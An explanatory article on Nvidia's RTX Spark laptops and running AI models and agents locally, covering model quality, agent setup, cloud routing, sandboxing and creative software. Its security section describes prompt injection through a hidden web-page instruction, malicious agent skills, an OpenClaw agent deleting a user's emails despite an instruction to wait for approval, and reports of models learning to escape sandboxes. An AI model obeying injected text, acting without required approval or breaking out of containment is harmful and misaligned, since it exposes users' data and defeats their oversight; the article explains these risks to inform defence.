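Suppose the text so far is "The tenant must", and the teacher gives "pay" a probability of 0.7 and "sign" 0.3, while the two-bit model gives each 0.5. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.5 for "pay" and 0.3 for "sign", which add up to 0.8. The larger ones, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 1.2. The loss is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.33, and training adjusts the parameters to bring it closer to zero.

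Someone who downloads an ordinary model and rounds it to two bits at home skips all this and should expect a larger loss. Four bits is much safer, though small models, at least, still lose some quality. At 16 bits, Bolt E4B came first on 15 of 21 tests against two similar models. The four-bit version came first on 11, and on none of the four that involve using tools over several turns, which is a drawback in a model meant for agents.

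### How many months behind?

People often describe the gap by how long ago the best proprietary models were as good as an open-weight model is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

A model can be only a short time behind the best ones and still score much lower. In October, Kimi was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points because the big American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

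Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Both estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those that need a rack of servers, so a laptop owner is further behind than the estimates indicate. A rough estimate for a 128GB machine starts from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model with about 550 billion parameters. In June the AI bench rated it the strongest Western open-weight model, with 48 points against 54 for the leading Kimi model of the time. Artificial Analysis seems to have changed its scale since then, so these scores can't be compared with the October ones. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reports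 Nvidia's claim that Super VL is comparable to the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size.

If that is right, a 128GB laptop could run in October what needed a server in June. Open-weight models were already about four months behind the best models, and Ultra was not the best open-weight model, so the laptop would be at least eight months behind.

Bolt is probably further behind. It scores 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, the same score Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, 16 months before Bolt came out. A single test is weak evidence for the size of the lag, which may be longer because Bolt's training targeted this test.

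Public tests in general seem to overstate how good open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Models of a given size are improving quickly, which is encouraging for anyone who buys a laptop now. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from March 2026, scored 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its October successor, which is the same size, scored 61.9%. Even the two-bit Bolt easily beats the March model. Scores for factual knowledge hardly changed, from 26.7% in March to 26.0% in October, perhaps because facts take up room in the parameters in a way that skills do not. NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.

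### What to keep on the laptop

Local models do best when the answer is in the material they are given. The tenant can reasonably ask Bolt to summarize her contract or find the clause about repairs, since Bolt scores only about five points below Super VL on long documents, but she should still check the clause. For questions about her city's law on rent increases, a model with web access is much safer than one that relies on memory, and she should not trust Bolt's answer at all if it has no connection.

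Laptops are also suited to narrow jobs, because a small model can specialize. Rastogi reports that Nvidia's transcription model ranked first on Hugging Face's speech recognition leaderboard with only about 4.3 billion active parameters. He also says that LFM3, a family of compact models from Liquid AI, can be used to sort an inbox, manage a calendar and read documents.

Cloud models have an advantage on long agent tasks. Bolt fails about half of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%, and neither corrects its mistakes. The first would complete a 6-step task correctly 74% of the time and the second 94%, which might be tolerable in both cases. For a 30-step task, the figures fall to 21% and 74%. Real agents correct some of their errors, but better models tend to correct more.

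The cloud models are worth using for difficult programming, or for advice where a mistake would have serious consequences, unless the text is too private to send.

A buyer who is unsure whether a local model would be good enough can find out before spending $5,899.99. Companies such as Baseten host Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on their servers, so she can try it on a few of her own tasks, preferably ones that involve nothing confidential.

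## What software for AI agents came with the launch, and how does it work?

At the October 16 launch, Nvidia offered guided setup for six AI agents, "skills" that let agents operate some of its programs, and PAIR, which lets other computers at home use the laptop's graphics processor. On October 28 it added a way to share the graphics processor between agents and other programs, new models for speech and small jobs, and a router that can send harder tasks to the cloud.

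Owners have to install most of this software themselves. The PCs ship with few AI features turned on, according to Paul Thurrott in *Local AI on RTX Spark* (2026), TWiT.tv's summary of his show. Thurrott's website had earlier called the platform a great disappointment. He lists three things an owner needs: an assistant app, a runtime (the program that runs the model) and a model. The runtime usually comes with the app.

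### How an agent sorts a folder of clips

Suppose a streamer has 12 recorded clips. She wants an agent to remove the background noise and sort the clips into folders by topic. With Hermes as the agent and llama.cpp as the runtime, the work goes roughly like this:

1. llama.cpp loads the model into memory and waits for requests at an address on the laptop itself. According to NVIDIA's *Agent-ready models for Hermes*, this address has to accept the request format that OpenAI uses for its cloud service. Switching from a cloud model to a local one is therefore mostly a matter of changing the address.
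2. Hermes sends the model the streamer's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. One tool might list the files in a folder, and another might move a file.
3. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details, such as the folder to look in. It can't open the folder itself, because all it produces is text.
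4. Hermes runs the tool and adds the result, here 12 file names, to the conversation.
5. Hermes sends the longer conversation back to the model, which picks the next tool. A name like "clip_0412" doesn't reveal the topic, so the model might request a transcript of the clip and then have Hermes move the file to a folder called "Interviews".
6. The loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply, such as "All 12 clips are sorted", instead of a tool request.

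(vLLM can do the same job as llama.cpp, but developers use it mainly on Linux.)

Sorting takes two requests per clip, or 24 in all. If the model reasons for 200 tokens before each request and uses another 80 to write it, the total is 6,720 tokens. That takes about eight and a half minutes at the 13.1 tokens a second that StorageReview measured for Qwen3.8 27B. The transcripts also stay in the conversation, so a folder of long recordings could fill the model's context.

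Skills can shorten such jobs. A skill is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Nvidia's skills cover Broadcast, which cleans up sound and webcam video; RTX Remix, which people use to remaster old games; and its Omniverse libraries for 3D simulation. Gibson says an agent can use the Broadcast skill to adjust effects during a stream or process a batch of recorded clips. The streamer's agent could clean up all 12 clips with one request, though it would still have to sort them one at a time.

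Skills help only with programs that someone has written them for. H Company, a French firm, is working on a more general method, in which the agent looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would. In June NVIDIA said this was "coming soon" to its PCs with support for local models. The method should work with almost any program, but the model has to find the right button at every step, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

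### Which of the six agents run on the PC?

Nvidia's launch announcement listed the six agents together, without separating those that can run on the PC from those that depend on the cloud.

| Agent | Main use | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | General tasks | On the PC, in the cloud or both |
| OpenClaw | General tasks | On the PC or in the cloud |
| Perplexity Portable Computer | Research and office work | On the PC, with cloud models for harder parts |
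| Pi | Programming | On the PC or in the cloud |
| GitHub Copilot | Programming | Normally in the cloud |
| WorkBuddy | Office work | Normally in the cloud |

Hermes, OpenClaw and Perplexity are the clearest choices for local use. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (September 2026) describes a simpler way to set up a local model in each of them on Windows, using llama.cpp. The evidence for Pi is one line in Rastogi, who lists it among the agents that can use Liquid AI's small models on the PC. Some code editors let Copilot use a local model, but it is not clear that the guided setup does this. WorkBuddy comes from the Chinese company Tencent, and before using it, a buyer with confidential documents should check where it sends them.

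Hermes has the most automatic setup. After one click, it detects the Nvidia graphics processor, chooses a model and settings, and downloads and starts the model. According to NVIDIA's *Run Hermes Agent with a Local LLM*, it can then remember information between sessions, write new skills for itself and run tasks on a schedule. Its owner can also give it instructions through Telegram, Discord or Slack. That is convenient away from home, but the messages pass through those companies' servers, even if the model runs on the laptop.

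Perplexity's agent was available only on Linux in September, with a Windows version still to come. It uses no Perplexity credits when it runs locally. For harder parts of a task, it can use more than 15 cloud models, and it asks for permission before sending them anything. In one of Nvidia's examples, an agent reads two years of brokerage summaries and tax returns to find avoidable fees, and cites the file and page for every figure. This is a good use for a local model because many people would hesitate to upload those documents, and the citations make the answer easy to check.

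OpenClaw's Windows app can set up a local model on any RTX graphics processor with at least 24GB of memory. Nvidia wrote that requirement for graphics cards, so it is harder to apply to a laptop with unified memory. If Windows lets the graphics processor use three-quarters of the memory, as the German tests suggest for the 128GB machines, a 32GB laptop would just meet the requirement and a 24GB one would not.

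### Is it easy to set up, and does it work?

Setup has become easier since the summer. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) complained in the headline of *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward* that installing OpenClaw on modest hardware was harder than "the internet wants you to think". Under Nvidia's August instructions for Hermes, which did not cover the Windows app, users had to start a vLLM server and chat with the agent in a terminal window. Nvidia allowed 30 minutes for this. At the October launch, Nvidia said that none of the six agents required a command line.

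An early tester agreed that setup was easy. Georgia Coggan installed Hermes on a 32GB ASUS ProArt P16, with Qwen3.8 27B running locally, for Creative Bloq's *I ran Blender via Nvidia's new RTX Spark AI agent*. She is not a professional artist and didn't know how to use Blender, the 3D program she wanted the agent to operate, so her experience was a fair test of whether beginners could get started. Coggan calls Hermes, Perplexity and OpenClaw "built-in" agents, but she still had to follow instructions to install Hermes.

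Users can also do without cloud models altogether. Łysoń (2026), in *W pełni lokalne AI do firmy*, ran his whole test this way on a ProArt P16. He gave the agent six invoices and 29 company documents, and at the end he cut off the internet to see whether it could still analyze documents and make decisions. Business buyers could sensibly repeat this test with their own files, because it quickly exposes any part of the setup that depends on a server.

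There is less evidence that the agents are reliable enough for daily work. Creative Bloq's *RTX Spark's local AI wants to be your chief of staff* describes a demonstration in which an agent with full access to a user's Google email, calendar and documents was supposed to summarize the day's priorities, find the right files and offer to take over some of the work. The writer thought that part of the pitch was still "PowerPoint‑stage ambition", and the headline says the agent is "not ready to run the office yet".

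The demonstration is also a poor example of privacy, because the emails are already on Google's servers and the agent needs a connection to fetch them. Running the model on the laptop still helps somewhat, by keeping a second company from receiving them.

### How PAIR shares the laptop with other computers

PAIR (Personal AI Router) lets an old laptop use a model on an RTX Spark machine in another room, and it can also spread an agent's work over several computers.

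Both computers need PAIR, and the owner has to approve the connection between them. PAIR then takes over the address that an agent uses to reach a local model, so the agent needs no changes. For each request, PAIR looks for a computer that is switched on, has the exact model requested and isn't too busy. It sends the request there and passes the answer back. If someone starts a game on the RTX Spark laptop, PAIR can send the next request to another computer.

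The first test version, which Nvidia released in September, worked with Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models. NVIDIA's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems* covers version 1.0.0, which added llama.cpp with CUDA support for RTX Spark. In that version, the display can understate the memory available on Windows PCs with unified memory, which could lead an RTX Spark owner to choose a smaller model than necessary.

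PAIR runs each request on only one computer, so it doesn't combine the memory of several. Two 64GB laptops together can't run gpt-oss-120b, for example. PAIR can speed up a single answer only by choosing a faster computer. It mainly helps when an agent splits a task among subagents, each with its own conversation with a model, because on one laptop their requests would compete for the same graphics processor.

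NVIDIA demonstrated this with Hermes and an invented household's inbox. Five subagents reviewed the emails and produced a plan for the week. The job took 18 minutes on average with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on one RTX Spark laptop, and 8 minutes 48 seconds when the laptop shared the work with a DGX Spark and an RTX 5090.

Three machines were therefore about twice as fast as one, but the RTX 5090 has at least three times the memory bandwidth of RTX Spark, so it might have matched the group's time by itself. Nvidia gave no time for the RTX 5090 alone, and it described the demonstration as unofficial and specific to that setup. PAIR is free to try for someone who already owns several suitable computers, but it is not a good reason to buy another one.

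Prompts stay on the home network only if the agent, the model and all the paired computers are local. PAIR encrypts traffic between the computers, but Nvidia advises reading its security policy before using PAIR on a shared or untrusted network. That would include Wi-Fi in a dormitory or shared office.

### What came on October 28

An agent that works in the background can slow down whatever its owner is doing. A new control in the NVIDIA App, under System > Advanced, lets the owner give priority to either the program she is using or the agent. It works only if hardware-accelerated GPU scheduling is on in the Windows settings. The control divides the graphics processor's computing time but presumably frees no memory. A 16GB model would still take up 16GB while the owner edits a video, so on a 32GB laptop she may have to shut the agent down.

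Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, the speech model that can label speakers and list a meeting's decisions, could help the streamer with her clips. It transcribes 40 languages and translates, so one model does what used to take several. A user can give it a list of product names or technical terms that it might otherwise get wrong. It came second among open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's ranking, with 80% fewer active parameters than the top model.

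At release, though, Transcribe was too big for most RTX Spark laptops. It has about 30 billion parameters, which take 60GB at 16 bits each, so only a 128GB machine had room for it. The promised NVFP4 version should take about 17GB and fit on a 32GB laptop, but not together with Qwen3.8 27B, which takes another 16GB. The streamer would need at least 64GB to keep both loaded. With less, her agent would have to transcribe all the clips first and then switch models to sort them.

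Liquid AI's LFM3 models are much smaller. The family includes models for text, images and audio, and "decision" models for tasks such as routing support tickets. According to Rastogi, the new 1.7-billion-parameter base model outperforms its 2.6-billion-parameter predecessor. At four bits per parameter, the new model would take less than 1GB, so even a 24GB laptop could keep it loaded beside a larger model and use it for simple, frequent jobs.

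### How Switchyard chooses between the laptop and the cloud

Nvidia released Switchyard in August as a free library for developers, and announced on October 28 that Hermes was adding it. By November 18 it was available there, according to Walker. NVIDIA describes several ways in which it can choose a model:

- **Classifier:** A language model reads the request and picks a suitable model for it. Later steps normally stay with that model.
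- **Stage router:** Before each step, Switchyard looks at how the agent's recent tool use has gone. Serious errors, or a long search that leads nowhere, favor the stronger model. Steady progress favors the cheaper one.
- **Escalation router:** The task starts on the cheaper model. Another model acts as a judge and checks the progress at every step. If the cheaper model keeps struggling, the whole session moves to the stronger one.
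- **Prefill router:** Switchyard runs the request through the reading phase of a language model. A small network, which the developer has trained on earlier tasks, uses the model's internal numbers to predict how likely each available model is to succeed. Switchyard then weighs those chances against cost and speed.

To see how the last method might work, suppose the network gives the laptop's model an 80% chance of success and a cloud model 92%, and the developer subtracts one point for every cent a request costs. If the cloud model charges 10 cents, it scores 82 against the laptop model's 80, so the request goes to the cloud. If it charges 15 cents, it scores 77 and the request stays on the laptop. The size of the penalty the developer sets for cost therefore decides many of the close cases.

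The best evidence for RTX Spark owners comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. It tested the escalation router on 145 multi-step tasks, such as customer support and investigating technical faults. The cheaper model was Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which fits on a 32GB laptop, and the stronger one was Claude Opus 4.8. Claude received 7% of the calls, and the total cost was 74% lower than with a frontier model alone, but accuracy fell by about 6 points.

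A six-point difference matters much more for some jobs than for others. It is acceptable for an agent that drafts replies to customers if somebody reads the drafts. The saving might also be larger on a laptop that its owner has already paid for, because Lightning's calls would then have no per-token charge.

A second test, by the coding company Cognition, is less relevant. Switchyard's stage router came within 2.8 points of Claude Opus 5 on difficult programming tasks, at about 28% lower cost, but the cheaper model was Kimi K2.7, which is far too large for a laptop. The result supports routing in general but is little evidence of how well a small local model would do in Kimi's place. NVIDIA lists larger savings from other partners, including the finance company Ramp, which cut costs by 58% with no loss of performance. Most of these also involve businesses choosing among models on servers.

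### What routing does to privacy

One call to the cloud can reveal the whole task, because a model needs the earlier conversation to continue it. LangChain's 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that almost everything would stay on the laptop.

Suppose the tenant's agent has read her contract and the local rules on rent, and the local model gets stuck on the fifth of six steps. If the escalation router moves the session to a cloud model, the first request will normally include everything the agent has read so far. The cloud company then receives her entire contract, even though the first four steps ran on her PC. If the judge is also a cloud model, the company may see parts of the contract earlier.

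All four methods choose by the kind of task, its difficulty, or its cost. As Nvidia describes them, none checks whether the text is private. A medical letter that is hard to interpret is therefore more likely to leave the laptop than a simple shopping list, though most people would want the opposite.

OpenShell, Nvidia's security software for agents, partly addresses this problem, and Hermes also added it in October. Nvidia said in June that OpenShell would be able to disguise personal information sent to the cloud and route requests according to the user's privacy rules. Disguising names would help the tenant somewhat, but the cloud model would still need the terms of her contract to answer the question, and an unusual clause or an address could identify her.

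Perplexity's default of asking first is better for private documents, provided that people read the request before they click "yes". The tenant can get stronger protection by not connecting Hermes to a cloud model at all, but she would then lose the cloud model's help on difficult questions.

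## How are AI agents on these PCs kept within limits?

Two pieces of software can limit what an agent does on an RTX Spark PC. An app's developer can use Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) to confine an agent with controls built into Windows. Nvidia's OpenShell adds rules that the owner can set. Both were available by December 2026, but only in apps that had adopted them.

### What can go wrong

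An ordinary Windows program can usually open any file that its user can. An agent with the same rights could read its user's tax returns while looking for a contract, email them to someone, or run a command that deletes them. Nobody can check everything an agent will do beforehand because, as Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) points out, an agent often generates new code for each request.

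The agent may also read text that someone wrote to mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives the tenant's request and the web pages it reads as one series of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. If a page about rent rules contains a hidden instruction to send any contract the agent finds to a certain address, the model may follow it.

Willison, the blogger who discussed the DGX Spark's speed, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for what he considers the most dangerous combination in an agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. The tenant's question about her rent involves all three. Running the model locally keeps her contract off an AI company's servers, but a misled agent could still send it elsewhere, so her privacy also depends on what the agent can contact.

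### What went wrong with OpenClaw

OpenClaw had several security problems in early 2026, before MXC existed. One flaw let an attacker take control of the agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. The developers fixed it at the end of January.

Soon afterwards, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public skill library. Many were designed to get password-stealing software onto the user's computer. OpenClaw responded by having the scanning service VirusTotal check the library's skills.

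In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's context, and in doing so it lost her instruction, without any interference from an attacker.

Microsoft later used OpenClaw as a test case. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* says that OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft, which then helped build a Windows app that runs the agent inside MXC.

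### How OpenShell works

OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can use only what a policy allows. The policy is a text file. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*, it lists the folders the agent can read or change, the user account the agent runs under, and the internet addresses each program can contact.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* divides the protection into four layers:

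| Layer | What it limits | What enforces it | Can the owner change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Which folders the agent can read or change | The operating system's kernel | No |
| Processes | Attempts to gain more rights or make dangerous system calls | The kernel | No |
| Network | Which addresses each program can reach | A proxy that all outgoing traffic passes through | Yes |
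| Models | Which AI models the agent can use | The same proxy | Yes |

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file. File rules enforced there are therefore much stronger than a written instruction such as "never open the tax folder", which the model can ignore. NVIDIA says that no instruction the agent receives can change the rules the kernel applies to it.

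By default, the proxy blocks every address that isn't in the policy. NVIDIA lists only one built-in exception, the address the agent uses to reach its model. The proxy also checks which program is making the connection, and blocks the connection if someone has replaced that program's file during the session. NVIDIA says the default file rules leave out the folders where developers keep login keys and cloud credentials.

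Other defaults are looser. Once the proxy has allowed a connection, it normally lets any data through. The owner can set it to inspect individual requests, for example so that the agent can read a site but not post to it. But the proxy starts in "audit" mode, which records forbidden requests and still lets them through. Nvidia recommends testing the rules in this mode and then switching to "enforce", which blocks those requests.

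Nvidia's guide describes the Linux version. The Windows version uses Microsoft's security features instead of Linux's, so some details may differ on an RTX Spark laptop.

### What Microsoft added to Windows

Microsoft previewed MXC in June and made it generally available on October 7. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), the finished developer kit came out the same day for the programming platforms Rust, .NET and Node.js. A developer declares which files and network addresses an agent needs, and MXC translates the list into controls that the operating system enforces.

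*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but it can't change those settings, even if doing so looks like the fastest way to finish the job. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these limits, so it can't give itself more access.

In June Microsoft described two kinds of isolation. Process isolation restricts which files and network connections a program can use. It is light and fast, which suits programming. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account and session, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard, so the agent can't read a password the user has just copied or type into the user's open windows.

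The separate account also gives the agent an identity, so Windows can record whether the agent or the user deleted a file. Microsoft had tried this earlier with its own assistant, running Copilot Actions under an agent account instead of the user's (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, considers identity the critical part of the new system, according to Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*.

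On an RTX Spark PC, the two systems can work together. According to NVIDIA, the Windows features are the foundation and provide identity and containment, while OpenShell lets the user decide what the agent may do and which requests may go to a cloud model. An app can also use MXC without OpenShell.

### An agent with one folder and one website

Suppose the tenant's agent runs in OpenShell. Her policy lets it read a folder called "Lease" and contact her city's housing website. With Nvidia's documented defaults, this is what would happen:

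| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the contract in "Lease" | Allowed |
| Change the contract | Blocked, because the folder is read-only |
| Open a tax return in another folder | Blocked |
| Look up the rent rules on the city's website | Allowed |
| Open a tenants' forum that the city links to | Blocked until the tenant approves it |
| Send the contract to an address hidden in a web page | Blocked until the tenant approves it |

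She can't give the agent access to the tax return while it is running. OpenShell fixes the file rules when it creates the sandbox, so she would have to delete the sandbox and create another with a wider policy. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents a misled agent from getting her to open another folder with one click.

The forum is easier to allow. OpenShell shows her the blocked request. If she approves it, OpenShell adds the forum to the policy, and the agent can contact it until she deletes the sandbox, even if she only wanted it to read one page. If she approves the hidden address in the last row without looking closely, the agent may send her contract there.

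According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, agents that use MXC can also explain which permission is missing, ask the user or an administrator for it if the app supports this, or find a safer way to do the task.

### What had shipped by December

At Microsoft's October event, Huang said agents would be a "nonstarter" without MXC. But on October 9, a week before the laptops went on sale, two of the agents best suited to local use, Hermes and Perplexity's Portable Computer, were still on Millward's list of programs awaiting MXC support.

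| Protection | Who gets it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MXC | Users of apps that support it, including OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot and LM Studio | Available since October 7 |
| OpenShell in Hermes | Hermes users | Announced October 28 |
| OpenShell in Portable Computer | Users of Perplexity's Windows app | Beta due in the first week of December |
| Prompt-injection detection in Microsoft Defender | Windows users, including consumers with Defender as their main antivirus | Available |
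| Control of local agents through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | Companies | Preview |
| Micro-virtual machines in MXC | Nobody yet | Planned |

The date for Perplexity comes from Delgado's *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (2026). Delgado adds that ServiceNow, a business software company, built its Arc desktop agent on OpenShell from the start.

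For someone who simply installs an agent, Defender comes closest to default protection. It looks for attacks but doesn't restrict what the agent can open. MXC helps only if the agent's developer uses it, and the programs Millward names don't include Pi or WorkBuddy, two of the six agents in Nvidia's guided setup. Before giving any agent access to private files, an owner should check in the app's settings whether a sandbox is on and which folders it includes.

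### What a sandbox can and cannot prevent

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the damage a misled model can do. Sandboxes follow this approach, and Nvidia makes a similarly modest claim for OpenShell, saying it reduces the "blast radius" of an attack, meaning how much the attack can affect.

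A sandbox would have helped with some of OpenClaw's problems more than others. An attacker who took control through the malicious link could have reached only the files and addresses the policy allowed. But some of the malicious skills came with instructions for users to install another program first, and a sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict programs that users install themselves.

It would not have saved Yue's emails either, because she had given the agent access to her inbox. To prevent cases like hers, an app needs to require approval before the agent deletes anything, and enforce this even when the model has lost the instruction. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says human confirmation can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions.

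When an agent asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests. A sandbox can reduce how often it needs to ask. In Delgado's example, a developer lets an agent edit and test code in one project without asking at every step, while the rest of the computer stays off limits. The agent may still ruin the project, but the developer can restore it from a backup.

Data can also leave through an address that the owner has approved. Nvidia calls each allowed address a potential path for stolen data and recommends listing only those the task needs. The tenant's city website is fairly safe, but an email service is much riskier because an agent that can send messages can send her contract to anyone.

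An agent might also break out of the sandbox. Microsoft said in June that research showed language models developing this ability. It plans to address the risk with the micro-virtual machine, which would use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of Windows. Microsoft suggests it for agents that handle sensitive data or run code from strangers. Until it arrives, agents in process isolation share a kernel with everything else on the PC, so a serious flaw in Windows could undermine the protection.

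That makes it important to install updates promptly. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarizes Dark Reading's reporting, Microsoft's monthly update fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in November, up from fewer than 100 in March. The figure covers far more than agent security.

### Who watches a local agent?

A company that runs a model in the cloud can look for signs of attack or misuse across all its users, suspend an account, or change the model for everyone. When the model runs on a laptop, its developer normally sees none of the work and can't fix the copy on the disk. This gives the user more privacy, but someone other than the developer has to do the monitoring.

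On a work PC, the employer mainly sets the limits. Microsoft (2026) says that IT departments must govern where AI runs, what it can access and what it can do. Its new tools can find 60 types of local agents on Windows PCs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), if a PC has an agent the company hasn't approved, Intune marks the PC as breaking the rules, and another Microsoft service then keeps that PC away from company data. Approved agents run under the company's policies and MXC.

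Even with these tools, a company has to decide who is responsible for each agent. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in its management service, Agent 365. It lists ownership among the questions this raises.

On a home PC, the owner has to monitor the agent. OpenShell records blocked connections as they happen, so the owner can see if the agent tried to contact an unfamiliar address. But the record is useful only if they check it, and checking is easy to forget when the agent works overnight.

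## What do the machines add for image, video and 3D work?

RTX Spark is most useful to people whose projects need more memory than an ordinary graphics card has, such as 3D artists with very detailed scenes. Video editors also benefit, because the chip can decode footage from professional cameras in hardware. It is less useful for Photoshop and Illustrator, which do much of their work on one processor core at a time. Adobe promised that Photoshop and Premiere would run up to twice as fast on the chip, but the figures Nvidia had released by late November don't show that.

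### Why creative programs gain from the chip

To render a 3D scene, the graphics processor needs the scene's shapes, lights and textures (the images that cover each surface). A detailed scene, like a large AI model, may be too big for an ordinary graphics card's memory but still fit in RTX Spark's shared memory.

Video editors benefit from a separate circuit that decodes compressed video. Many professional cameras record in 4:2:2 format, which stores the brightness of every pixel but the color of only every second one. Phones and cheaper cameras usually store color for only one pixel in four, and many PCs can decode only the latter in hardware. Editors therefore often convert 4:2:2 footage first, or make small stand-in copies called proxies. NVIDIA says its current decoders remove the need for this step, which can take hours.

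AI features, such as removing a stranger from a photo, run small neural networks. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running such networks, prepares each one for a particular graphics processor by merging some steps and choosing the fastest way to do the rest. The developer of an editing program has to add support for TensorRT, so a laptop's owner may see no benefit until an update arrives.

### What Adobe delivered, and when

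A native program is made for the PC's Arm processor, while a translated one was made for Intel and AMD processors, and Windows has to convert its instructions. Adobe's main programs moved to native versions in stages:

| Program | At launch, October 16 | By November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Premiere | Native beta | Faster AI features, more camera formats |
| Photoshop | Native beta | Faster Remove Tool, native Camera Raw |
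| Substance 3D Painter | "Coming soon" | Native public beta (version 12.2) |
| Illustrator | Translated | Native |
| InDesign | Translated | Native |

Photoshop has had a version for Arm processors since 2021, so its launch beta probably mattered more for using Nvidia's graphics processor than for avoiding the translation of x86 code.

In Premiere, four AI features now use TensorRT, according to Walker. Enhance Speech cleans up voice recordings, Object Mask picks out a person or thing so the editor can change it separately, Scene Edit Detection finds the cuts in a finished video, and Auto Reframe crops a wide video for a phone screen. The graphics processor also speeds up the Film Impact transitions and effects. The update improves support for raw footage from Canon, Red and ARRI cameras, which matters to professionals but not to people who edit phone clips.

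Photoshop's update was smaller than originally planned. When Nvidia unveiled the chip, Adobe's *Your creative work, supercharged* (2026) described a rebuilt Photoshop that would use the graphics processor to combine layers and apply live filters, and would add brushes that imitate oil and watercolor. By November, photographers had received a faster Remove Tool and a Camera Raw that ran natively, but Adobe was still only previewing the new image engine at its MAX conference.

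### Was it twice as fast?

Adobe promised "up to 2x faster AI, editing, coloring and effects" in Premiere and Photoshop, but didn't name the computer or earlier version it was comparing against. Stout reported in *Adobe RTX Spark* that the company repeated the claim on October 16, and that the updates would start arriving later in the year.

| Work | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI, editing, color and effects in Premiere and Photoshop | Up to twice as fast | Not stated |
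| Everyday H.264 videos in Premiere | More than 50% quicker turnaround | Not stated |
| Illustrator | Up to 30% higher performance | Its translated version |

The first figure is Adobe's, and the other two are from Nvidia's November 18 announcement. H.264 is the most common format for finished videos. "50% quicker" could mean that an export that took 12 minutes now takes 6, or that the program works at one and a half times its old speed and the export takes 8. Only the first reading would match the promised doubling, and only for one kind of job.

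The Illustrator figure has a clear baseline, the translated version of the program. At best, a task that took 10 seconds in that version would take 7.7 in the native one. The comparison doesn't show whether Illustrator would run faster than on a buyer's current Intel laptop.

Stout also reports a gain of about five times in one step of making videos searchable on Frame.io, Adobe's service for sharing and reviewing video. The results are early and come from selected work. The step runs on servers, so customers don't need an RTX Spark laptop to benefit.

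### How the laptops do in independent tests

Reviewers mostly liked the graphics processor. Creative Bloq's *ASUS ProArt P14 (2026, RTX Spark) review* found that the small ASUS, with the 20-core chip and 32GB of memory, produced "some excellent scores" and lasted all day on a charge. It listed the price and programs that still needed updates as drawbacks.

Its specifications list memory that runs at 9,400 million transfers a second, so at least this RTX Spark laptop has the 300GB/s of bandwidth that the press reported.

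Chiappetta praised the chip's graphics performance but listed low single-core scores among its weaknesses. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark*, Apple likewise wins on the processor, but Nvidia's graphics processor "just broke my testing charts".

This split affects some creative jobs much more than others. A 3D renderer can divide an image into thousands of small pieces and work on them at the same time, which suits a graphics processor. Many steps in Photoshop have to happen one after another, so one fast processor core helps more than thousands of graphics cores.

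Nvidia wants to compete directly with the MacBook Pro, according to Windows Central, but tests from before the launch suggest this will be hard. Osthoff (2026), in *Apple's M5 Pro & M5 Max easily beat the RTX 5090*, compared laptops using PugetBench, which measures how quickly a computer completes real tasks in creative programs, and found that Apple's chips beat even laptops with Nvidia's top graphics card.

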